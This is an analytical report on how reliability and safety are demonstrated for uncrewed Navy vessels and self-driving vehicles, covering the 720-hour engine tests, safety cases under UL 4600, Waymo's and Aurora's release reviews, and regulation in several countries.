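The Navy wanted its medium and large uncrewed vessels to operate at sea for at least 30 days without maintenance or repair. In 2020 the Senate Armed Services Committee said it knew of no uncrewed vessel of that size or complexity that had done so, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Navy Large Unmanned Surface and Undersea Vehicles* (2021). The committee understood that the Overlord prototypes had run continuously for two to three days at most and had about a quarter of the planned large vessel's tonnage. It recommended $70 million for testing engines and generators and $45 million for developing autonomy.

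Congress put the requirement into section 122 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2021. A programme could not pass Milestone B, the Pentagon decision that starts formal development, until the Navy had qualified at least one representative propulsion system and one electrical system. Each had to run on land for at least 720 continuous hours, or 30 days, without any maintenance. The Senate had wanted at least two main engines and generators tested.

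In a June 2021 notice reposted by SAM Daily (2021), the government proposed that vendors test their engines in their own facilities and obtain a qualification from ABS, a ship classification society. It also asked how variants within an engine family differed, which matters because a test of one variant may not apply to another.

### What one successful run proves

The first engine to pass was a 1,550-kilowatt Caterpillar in Chesapeake, Virginia. The test began with 100 hours of pre-testing, followed by 720 hours in which nobody was allowed to touch the equipment (U.S. Navy, 2023). The U.S. Navy (2024) reported that six industry teams had passed by December 2024 with engines from Caterpillar, Cummins and MTU, and concluded that propulsion systems were mature enough to power an uncrewed ship for 30 days without maintenance.

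One run only weakly supports that conclusion. If failures come at a constant rate, the rule for a clean record gives a 95% lower limit on the mean time between failures of 720 ÷ 3, or 240 hours. An engine that failed every 240 hours on average would have a 5% chance of passing the test, and the same chance of completing a 30-day mission, which is as long as the test.

More runs of the same design would raise the limit, as the table shows.

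| Clean 720-hour runs | Lower limit on mean time between failures | Lower limit on the chance of completing 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 240 hours | 5% |
| 2 | 480 hours | 22% |
| 6 | 1,440 hours | 61% |
| 14 | 3,400 hours | 81% |
| 29 | 7,000 hours | 90% |

Twenty-nine runs would take one engine almost two and a half years, but 29 engines could complete them in a month. Testing many engines would also show how much engines of the same design vary. The six teams' results don't count as six runs in this table because the teams tested different machines.

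A single pass still helps rule out bad designs. An engine that failed every 100 hours on average would have less than a one-in-1,000 chance of lasting 720 hours. Engineers also have other reasons to trust established commercial engines, so they needn't assume that the true average is as low as 240 hours. But much of the experience behind that trust comes from engines that people maintained, and the test was supposed to show how an engine runs without maintenance.

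The calculation also assumes one attempt. An engine with a mean time between failures of 720 hours has a 37% chance of passing in one attempt, but a 75% chance of passing at least once in three. The Navy announced the successes but not how many attempts each team made. The final test, of an MTU engine in Tooele, Utah, lasted 78 days, from 19 June to 5 September. A 720-hour run and 100 hours of pre-testing would account for about 34 of those days. Installation, a pause or a failed first attempt could explain the rest, but the Navy gave no reason.

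### From an engine on land to a ship at sea

Real failure rates often change with age. Pre-testing helps expose faulty parts that would fail early, which is sensible if every engine gets the same pre-testing before it enters service. Wear is harder to deal with. A seal that always fails after 1,000 hours would pass every 720-hour test on a new engine, then fail during the ship's second month at sea. Starting the test with an engine already near its next scheduled overhaul would reveal more about later missions.

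The 2021 law required equipment in "vessel-representative form, fit, and function", but a stationary engine hall doesn't reproduce a ship's rolling or the salt air. A ship also needs its pumps, steering, sensors and communications to work. If it depended on ten systems, each with a 95% chance of lasting a 30-day mission, the chance of all ten lasting would be only about 60%.

Designers can improve those odds with spare equipment. If each of two engines had a 61% chance of lasting the month, and either could bring the ship home, the chance that at least one would last would be 85%. That figure assumes the engines fail independently. Contaminated fuel could stop both, a common-cause failure that testing each engine separately won't reveal.

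Voyages test the whole ship, but they have been short compared with the missions. Defense-Aerospace's *Congress Wants Navy Drone Ships Built With No Crew Option* (2025) describes the first open-ocean transit of Defiant, a ship designed by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, never to carry a crew. Defiant covered more than 1,100 nautical miles in five days. Even if nothing failed, five days would give a lower limit of only 40 hours on the mean time between failures.

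### How Congress moved the test

In December 2025 Congress repealed the 2021 rule and replaced it with another 720-hour requirement, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Navy Large Unmanned Surface Vessels (USVs)* (2026), and the test is now a contract term.

| | 2021 law | December 2025 law |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the test | Before Milestone B, and so before a detailed design or construction contract | Before the Navy accepts delivery |
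| Place | On land | On land or at sea |
| Equipment | Propulsion and electrical systems | "Any of" the propulsion and electrical systems |
| Consequence of not passing | No construction contract | No delivery, and a cap on advance payments of 80% (90% for small businesses) |

With the new timing, a shipyard may discover a weakness after it has built the ship around the engine. But a test at sea could be more realistic than one on land, and the payment cap gives the builder a reason to find problems early. The phrase "any of the following" is more worrying because it could mean that a run by either system is enough, whereas the 2021 law clearly required both.

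The repeal also ended a requirement in the 2021 law that the official responsible for Milestone B decide how many vessels and separate test events the Navy would need to show that the ships worked in operation, which performance measures to test, and on what schedule. The replacement has no such provision, though other acquisition rules may still require a test plan.

The Navy merged its medium and large vessels into the Modular Attack Surface Craft programme in 2025, then cancelled that competition in favour of a family of medium vessels. Gassler, testifying for the Navy, told the Senate that after years of testing prototypes, the technology and industry's investment were sufficient to go directly to a competitive marketplace instead of paying for more prototypes. The new 720-hour rule covers any programme for medium or large uncrewed surface vessels, so it should apply to the replacement.

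### Navigation has no 720-hour test

Congress treated navigation software less strictly than engines. Section 227 of the 2021 act listed autonomous navigation and avoiding other vessels among the critical subsystems. Before buying a vessel with research funds, the Navy had to certify that these subsystems had been demonstrated in representative form. The subsystems also had to meet the Pentagon's minimum performance requirements, or the Navy needed a plan for meeting them later. The section required no specific number of hours, miles or encounters.

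Hours would be a poor measure anyway, because an engine works throughout a voyage but collision avoidance is tested only when another vessel comes near. If the software mishandles one encounter in 100, a ship that meets 20 others during an ocean crossing has an 82% chance of completing it without a mistake, while a ship that meets none is certain to do so. Encounters are therefore a better unit of exposure than days or miles. Showing that the software mishandles fewer than one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 consecutive successes. Simulation could run that many concrete scenarios of crossing, overtaking and head-on approaches, but only a few could be repeated at sea.

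Human benchmarks exist for some busy waters. A 2019 newspaper column quoted by the Congressional Research Service reported that nearly 100,000 ships a year pass through the Singapore Strait, and that there were more than 75 collisions or groundings there in the previous year. That is about one accident per 1,300 transits. An uncrewed fleet would need about 4,000 transits without an accident to show that its accident rate is no higher. It could need as few as 2,000 if every accident was a collision between two ships, because each collision would then count against both. Ten vessels that each passed through once a week would take four to eight years to complete that many transits.

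Even that result would apply only to the strait. Its traffic is mostly merchant shipping on fixed routes, whereas a naval vessel may loiter, change course often or sail with a group of warships. A benchmark for such missions would have to come from crewed naval vessels doing similar work, with their time at sea and close encounters recorded in the same way.

Military vehicles that drive off-road present a similar difficulty, because how often they need help depends on the terrain. Suppose a vehicle covers 1,000 miles and its safety driver steps in ten times. The average is one intervention per 100 miles, but with so few interventions the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about one per 54 miles to one per 210. The average may also be far from the rate on any particular terrain. If eight of the ten interventions occurred in 50 miles of scrub, the vehicle needed help about every 6 miles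 there and every 475 miles elsewhere.

### When people step in

The engine tests had a clear definition of intervention, since any maintenance counted as failure. Accounts of voyages are usually vaguer. According to the 2019 column, Sea Hunter travelled between Hawaii and San Diego "without human intervention". That could mean that nobody steered the ship, that nobody boarded it to make repairs, or both.

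A useful log would therefore list repairs, remote steering and advice separately, and record what prompted each. It would also record whether an escort vessel or a person on board was ready to act, because either may have changed how much risk the testers accepted. As with cars, replaying each encounter in simulation would be more informative than counting interventions.

Remote supervision needs testing too. In 2020 the Navy was planning a weeks-long experiment in which sailors ashore would command an Overlord vessel, partly to learn what functions their control system needed. When a ship completes a voyage under such supervision, the result depends partly on the sailors' decisions and the communications link. To test how the ship behaves alone, testers would have to cut the link for part of the voyage, preferably in traffic.

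Several of the Navy's prototypes can carry a crew, which makes faults easier to find and repair. But Defense-Aerospace argues that a crew option can hide gaps in reliability. In December 2025 Congress barred the Navy from ordering the first batch of Modular Attack Surface Craft until it certified that the vessels were purpose-built to operate without human support systems. The Navy has since cancelled the competition for that programme, and because the restriction refers to the programme by name, it may not apply to the new one.

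### Prototypes without a pass mark

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined four of the Navy's surface and undersea prototype efforts in *Uncrewed Maritime Systems* (2022). It reviewed all the available test strategies and prototyping plans and found no measurable criteria for deciding when a prototype was ready for the next phase. The Navy had been operating Sea Hunter and Seahawk since fiscal year 2020, and had received two Overlord vessels and ordered two more. Pentagon guidance recommends setting milestones and measures for each prototype and planning the next phase within the first year. Navy officials told the GAO that it was too early to set measurable criteria.

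Flexibility in judging tests is reasonable while engineers are still learning what a new kind of ship can do. But if nobody sets a standard beforehand, officials can choose the measure after seeing the result, and almost any voyage can count as a success. The risk is greater in small test programmes, which produce too few results for anyone to check the chosen measure against a second set.

GAO also found a gap in how the Navy certifies ships as safe to operate. On a crewed ship, people have to demonstrate many of the necessary skills. Naval engineers told GAO that software would have to complete certifications in place of crews, and officials expected the work to take several years. They needed data from the prototypes to write the new standards, but the prototyping plans gave little detail on how the voyages would provide it. For example, the plan for the medium vessel listed the certifications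 it would need, including safety and information security, but did not explain how the prototypes would help develop them.

The software will keep changing while this happens. The Navy planned a Rapid Autonomy Integration Lab, where engineers could build updates and test them on simulated vessels before trying them on prototypes in the water. It also planned common software rules so programs from different contractors would work together. This should let several kinds of vessel share improvements, and possibly faults. As with cars, each update makes the earlier record weaker evidence of reliability, and repeating long voyages takes time.

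The auditors found that the Navy had no schedule linking the development of this digital infrastructure to the vessels or to decisions about buying more of them, so results could arrive after the purchase they were meant to inform. GAO's *Robotic Autonomous Systems* (June 2026) reported that after several decades of research, the Navy had had limited success in turning such systems into acquisition programmes and risked not meeting the fleet's urgent needs. Those needs are a reason to buy ships sooner, as the Navy now intends, but buying sooner leaves less time to find out how the ships fail.

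## How the evidence is combined into a decision to release

The GAO found that the Navy had no measurable criteria for deciding when a prototype was ready for its next phase. Robotaxi developers set such criteria, and they use a safety case to argue that a vehicle meeting them is acceptably safe. The safety case has to connect mileage, scenario scores, simulations and tests of remote support, which can't be added together because they measure different things.

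### A small safety case

Suppose a company wants to run 100 driverless cars in a suburb where human drivers have two injury crashes per million miles. Its top claim is that running the current software in these cars, in this suburb, poses no unreasonable risk. The table lists three sub-claims, with evidence invented for this example.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Doubt that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards: if a part fails, the car still stops safely | Engineers caused 300 faults on a track, and the car stopped safely every time | The failure rate could still be 1%, and engineers may have overlooked some faults |
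| Driving behaviour: the car injures people less often than human drivers do | Over 3 million supervised miles, with every takeover replayed in simulation, one contact would probably have injured someone | The upper limit is 1.6 per million miles, and the replays rest on assumptions about how other people react |
| Operations: remote staff can support 100 cars | In a load test, staff answered within 20 seconds at four times the normal demand | A power cut could raise demand further |

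Setting out the argument like this exposes its weak points. If the rate for human drivers were really 1.5 injury crashes per million miles, the driving evidence would no longer support the second sub-claim. If the company is 95% sure of each sub-claim, it may be only 85% sure that all three are true. Even if all three are true, the top claim might be false, because none of them covers an attacker who takes over the cars' software.

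The company can also limit the harm a mistaken release would cause. If it caps the first three months at one million miles, it should expect no more than about 1.6 injury crashes, even at the upper limit of the estimated crash rate.

### What UL 4600 asks for

The main standard for such arguments is UL 4600, first published in April 2020 by Underwriters Laboratories (2020), an American standards and testing organisation. According to the American National Standards Institute's catalogue entry, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), it applies to vehicles that operate without human supervision, and a third edition followed in 2023.

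UL 4600 requires a safety case made up of claims, arguments and evidence, and it includes long lists of topics developers might miss, from maintenance to emergency responders. According to ANSI's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), the first edition also required a log of hazards but no particular design process. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021), which used a draft of the standard, says that developers who claim a car's perception works acceptably must report at least how often it misses real objects and how often it detects objects that don't exist.

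UL 4600 does not specify how low those error rates must be, and it sets no pass mark or acceptable level of risk. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) points out that the standard defines "safe" as having an acceptable risk as defined by the safety case, so the developer decides what counts as safe and then argues that the car meets that definition. A company can therefore conform to UL 4600 by arguing thoroughly that its car meets a lenient target.

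### How Waymo approves a release

Waymo has published its method for building a safety case and its criteria for approving a release, but not the safety case itself. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) divides hazards into three layers. Architectural hazards, such as a blind spot between sensors, come from the vehicle's design. Behavioural hazards come from how the vehicle drives. Operational hazards, such as a stranger getting into the car, come from the service around it.

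For each test method, Waymo states an acceptance criterion and argues that the criterion is reasonable and that credible evidence shows the software meets it. It also records which hazards the method leaves out. For example, the collision avoidance tests that Kusano and colleagues describe cover only conflicts that other people start, and only with a car in full working order.

Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, list the twelve criteria that Waymo reviews before a release.

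| Criterion | What Waymo checks |
|---|---|
| System safety | Engineers have analysed hazards, including faults and misuse, and reduced those above a target |
| Cybersecurity | How feasible attacks are and how much harm they could do |
| Verification and validation | Each requirement has passed a measurable test, or someone is tracking the remaining risk |
| Collision avoidance testing | Results against a reference driver model |
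| Predicted collision risk | Expected crashes per million miles, by severity, against a human benchmark |
| Impeded progress | Rates of improper stops, slow driving and stranded cars |
| Rules of the road | Test scores and rates of violations |
| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| High severity | Performance in situations likely to cause serious injury, and how often new ones turn up |
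| Conservative severity estimates | The worst plausible result of each known bug |
| Risk management | Staff resolve risks above "very low" within set times |
| Field safety | Monitoring can detect new dangers and suspend service |

Each method has an owner, who proposes targets for the Safety Board to approve in advance. Setting the targets first makes it harder to lower the standard after a disappointing result. The owner of each method then writes a report on the release. A steering committee of senior leaders weighs the reports and makes a recommendation, and the Safety Board decides whether to approve the release.

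The board also decides how to release the software. It can leave out a new condition such as denser fog, introduce the release gradually, cap the fleet's total mileage, and give a city with less familiar weather a smaller share. Like the cap in the small example, these limits reduce the harm a wrong prediction could do.

Waymo repeats the review and reconfirms the targets for every new release. It combines tests of the new software with driving data from earlier versions that it considers still relevant. This pooling has a weakness, because an update can change behaviour that nobody expected it to change. A new sensor set or vehicle model may lead to additional reviews.

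The board weighs the criteria by judgement, and none automatically outranks the others. Favarò and colleagues argue that nobody can yet combine such different risks into one number. They say that a single event can still block a release or restrict a fleet, and that both have happened. But their paper gives no targets, so an outsider can't tell how strict the review is. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) acknowledges that the industry has no consensus on how to judge readiness.

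Three months after publishing these criteria, Waymo released software that led its cars to pass stopped school buses. The software had reached most of the fleet before Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case, so the gradual rollout did little to contain the fault.

### Aurora's version

Aurora organises its safety case around five principles: the truck should drive proficiently, fail safely, keep improving, withstand threats such as cyberattacks, and come from a trustworthy company. It has published the top four levels of its framework, but not the supporting evidence. Waymo has published less of its argument's structure. One version of Aurora's safety case, for driverless trucks that customers own and operate, has about 550 claims, and Aurora assigns each to a team that must produce the evidence for it, according to Future Transport News' *The Lifecycle of a Safety Case at Aurora*.

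A large number of claims doesn't prove that the vehicles are safe. If the company were 99% sure of each of 550 independent claims, the chance that all were true would be only 0.4%. Many of the claims must overlap or concern backups, so one false claim wouldn't necessarily be dangerous, but somebody has to know which claims would be dangerous if false.

Aurora's *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025) explains that a claim closes when its requirement passes its tests. If the requirement fails, the Safety Review Board, made up of senior leaders, can have the risk resolved or reduced, or can accept it. A closed claim can therefore include a known risk that the board has accepted. Aurora requires a closed safety case before any driverless launch. It writes a separate case for each use, because claims about a safety driver's training become irrelevant once the vehicle runs without one.

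As part of its evidence for the Dallas–Houston launch, Aurora simulated fatal heavy-truck crashes that happened on that route from 2018 to 2022. The company found that its system would have prevented all 29 crashes in which it could have been driving the truck that started the crash. Like Waymo's crash reconstructions, these simulations provide evidence only about mistakes that human drivers make, and 29 successes are consistent with a failure rate of up to 10% in similar cases.

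### Three standards of "safe enough"

Waymo and Aurora both have to decide how much risk is acceptable, and there are three main standards for deciding this. The first, absence of unreasonable risk, comes from engineering standards and resembles the wording of American vehicle safety law. Under ISO 26262, a standard on failures of vehicle electronics, a risk is unreasonable if society's moral views make it unacceptable in a given context. A car that rarely crashes could still fail this test if it sometimes does something intolerable. *Risk Management Core* (2023) explains that a developer still needs acceptance criteria, because the definition doesn't set a numerical limit.

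One release criterion, often called a positive risk balance, is that the vehicles be safer than the average human driver. Comparing crash rates can test this directly, but the human average includes drunk and distracted drivers.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is more demanding. It requires the government's safety principles to aim for vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and for roads that are safer overall than they would be without automation. British courts already judge motorists by what a competent and careful driver would do, so judges and police have long applied this standard to single events. It is harder to apply to a crash rate, because no database records how many miles careful drivers drive.

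Suppose average drivers crash four times per million miles and careful drivers crash twice. A fleet that crashes three times per million miles is safer than the average driver but fails the British standard, which is based on careful drivers. A fleet that crashes once per million miles meets both benchmarks, but a regulator could still find its risk unreasonable if it regularly drove past stopped school buses.

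### Should cars go out when they are only slightly better?

Kalra and Groves (2017) argued in RAND's *The Enemy of Good* that waiting for nearly perfect cars would lead to more deaths. They modelled hundreds of possible futures and compared releasing cars that were 10% safer than human drivers with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. Early release saved more lives in nearly all of these futures, in some cases hundreds of thousands over several decades, partly because the cars kept improving after release.

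If a country has 35,000 road deaths a year and automated cars take over a fifth of the driving, reducing deaths in that fifth by 10% would save 700 lives a year. Waiting five years for a better car would therefore mean 3,500 more deaths.

Proving that the cars lower the death rate by 10% would take between 11 billion and 215 billion miles of driving, according to Kalra and Paddock's figures. If the cars are actually 10% worse, the same policy leads to 700 more deaths a year. A first fleet is far too small to save many people, so the case for releasing it depends almost entirely on what the company learns from it.

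Others object to how the policy distributes risk. Suppose human driving in a city kills 60 vehicle occupants and 40 pedestrians a year, and automated driving would kill 30 and 50. Total deaths would fall by a fifth, but more pedestrians would die, even though they never agreed to the trial and may never ride in the cars. Koopman and Widen argue in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2023) that a lower total doesn't excuse shifting risk onto vulnerable people or driving negligently.

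Defenders of early release can reply that human driving also imposes risk on pedestrians without their consent, and that delaying release also harms people. This argument is strong if the developer can show that no group becomes worse off. It is weaker when the evidence covers a few million miles of driving, because pedestrian deaths are too rare to compare over that distance.

### What authorities do with the evidence

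In the United States, no federal agency tests how well an ADS drives before its release. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal standards, which mostly concern equipment such as brakes and airbags. NHTSA can investigate afterwards and require a recall if it finds a defect that poses an unreasonable risk. Axios' *Aurora offers an open book test for self-driving cars* (2021) observed that companies would decide when their cars were safe unless Congress acted. This system lets a company fix and reissue software quickly, but a fault may first appear when the vehicles are already driving on public roads.

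California also requires permits, and under its 2026 rules a company needs a safety case and a minimum test mileage before it can deploy commercially. The DMV shares oversight with the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger service. The DMV approved a larger operating area for Waymo on 21 November 2025, and in January 2026 Waymo asked the commission to approve its updated passenger safety plan. The DMV can also restrict a permit later, as it did when it barred Waymo from freeways.

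The European Union uses type approval, in which an authority examines a design before the manufacturer may sell it. Regulation 2022/1426 covers fully automated vehicles and, as adopted, applied to small series of up to 1,500 cars of each type per year. Authorities audit the manufacturer's safety management, check its simulations and run their own tests. The regulation also suggests an aggregate risk of one death per ten million hours of operation. At 25 mph, that is one per 250 million miles, a little over a third of the American death rate that Kalra and Paddock used. A manufacturer would have to drive 750 million miles without a death to demonstrate that rate, so it has to rely on other evidence.

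The UN rules adopted in June 2026 take a similar approach. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's briefing on the draft, says the rules centre on a safety case instead of a single performance figure. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that countries adopted identical rules in two votes because they belong to two different treaties. Members of one treaty recognise one another's approvals. The other treaty includes the United States and China, and its members must write the rules into national law before they become binding.

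The regulation for mutual recognition, number 185, covers cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). Reports differ on when it takes effect. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* reported that it was expected to take effect in about a month, while a UN official told AFP that it would do so in January 2027. The later date fits the six-month period for objections, which began on 30 July. The FIA, which represents motoring clubs worldwide, warned in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* that the rules are a beginning and don't validate the technology.

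Britain's Act makes a company legally responsible for how its authorised vehicles drive, and makes it a crime to withhold safety information from the regulator or give it false information. The government planned to offer permits for pilot passenger services from spring 2026 and to have the full system in force in the second half of 2027. In China, robotaxi companies get permission city by city and usually go through supervised testing and trial service before charging fares. Under a national pilot that four ministries began in November 2023, a manufacturer and a fleet operator apply together through a city, and the vehicle must pass product tests before it drives on a limited set of roads.

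### Watching for trouble after release

A release decision is partly a prediction that the cars will meet the targets used to approve them, and *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* describes monitoring as the way to find out whether they do. UL 4600 requires developers to do this with safety performance indicators, measures used to detect rising risk or a false assumption in the safety case. Edge Case Research (2020), a company that helped create the standard, suggests checking whether the system behaves safely, whether the safety case's assumptions are true, and whether the field data look as expected.

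One assumption in the small safety case was that staff could answer within 20 seconds, so the company should track response times and act if they lengthen. Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, point out that UL 4600 and related publications give many examples of indicators but often don't state how they contribute to safety. The paper proposes monitoring the indicators themselves to see whether they work as intended.

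Aurora uses hard braking as an example. One hard stop may be the right response to a surprise, so the company looks for a change in the rate. Suppose the 100 cars normally brake hard 15 times a day in total, and the company investigates any day with 28 or more. Chance alone would cause a false alarm about once in 600 days. If a new release doubled the rate, the chance of an alarm on the first day would be two in three. Detecting the same change in injury crashes would take months.

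Hard braking is useful evidence only if it is related to crashes. Guo and colleagues (2010) studied this using recordings of 69 crashes and 761 near-crashes from 100 ordinary American cars fitted with cameras and sensors. Near-crashes and crashes tended to rise and fall together. Counting both gave more precise results but tended to underestimate how much a given behaviour raised the risk.

Near misses may not predict crashes in the same way for software as for human drivers. Human near misses often involve a late but successful reaction, while an automated driving system that fails to detect a pedestrian may not brake at all, so it would hit someone without a series of close calls beforehand. More cautious software could also brake hard more often but crash less. A company with a large fleet can check how well its near misses predict minor crashes, but it will have too few deaths to check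 how well they predict fatal ones.

Indicators help only if somebody acts on them. Waymo's field safety team can recommend suspending all or part of the service, and Aurora lets any employee report a problem that might justify grounding its fleet. Neither company has published the thresholds at which it would pause operations. Setting thresholds in advance would make it harder for a company to justify continuing when a pause is expensive, although no list of thresholds could cover every new kind of failure.

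### Who checks the argument

Developers choose the criteria, produce the evidence and judge the result. UL 4600 requires an independent assessment as well as a self-audit, but the assessor may be an employee of the company, according to Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*. An employee can know the system well and have full access to the logs, but also depends on the company for a salary and may hesitate to delay a launch.

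Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, makes a different criticism. She argues that people who set out to show a system is safe tend to look for supporting evidence, and that a neat tree of claims can strengthen this confirmation bias. In their 2023 paper, Favarò and colleagues accept that the criticism may apply to Waymo. Their remedy is to add columns for limitations and counterarguments to each table of claims, and to have people who don't run the tests write the safety case. Another internal reviewer then looks for bias. These are sensible precautions, but outsiders can't see the counterarguments or judge whether Waymo had good reasons to reject them.

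The external auditor TÜV SÜD reviewed Waymo's remote assistance and Aurora's safety management system, but neither audit measured how often the vehicles would crash. Aurora argues that a safety case needs evidence about process as well as the product, because process evidence shows that the tests were rigorous. In the small example, the 300 fault tests without a failure would indeed be weak evidence if engineers had discarded the failures, and an auditor could discover that. To judge performance, the auditor would also need to choose some of the tests and see the raw results.

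A business partner can be a stricter check than an auditor. Aurora had closed its safety case, but Paccar, which built its trucks, still got the company to put an observer back in the driver's seat.
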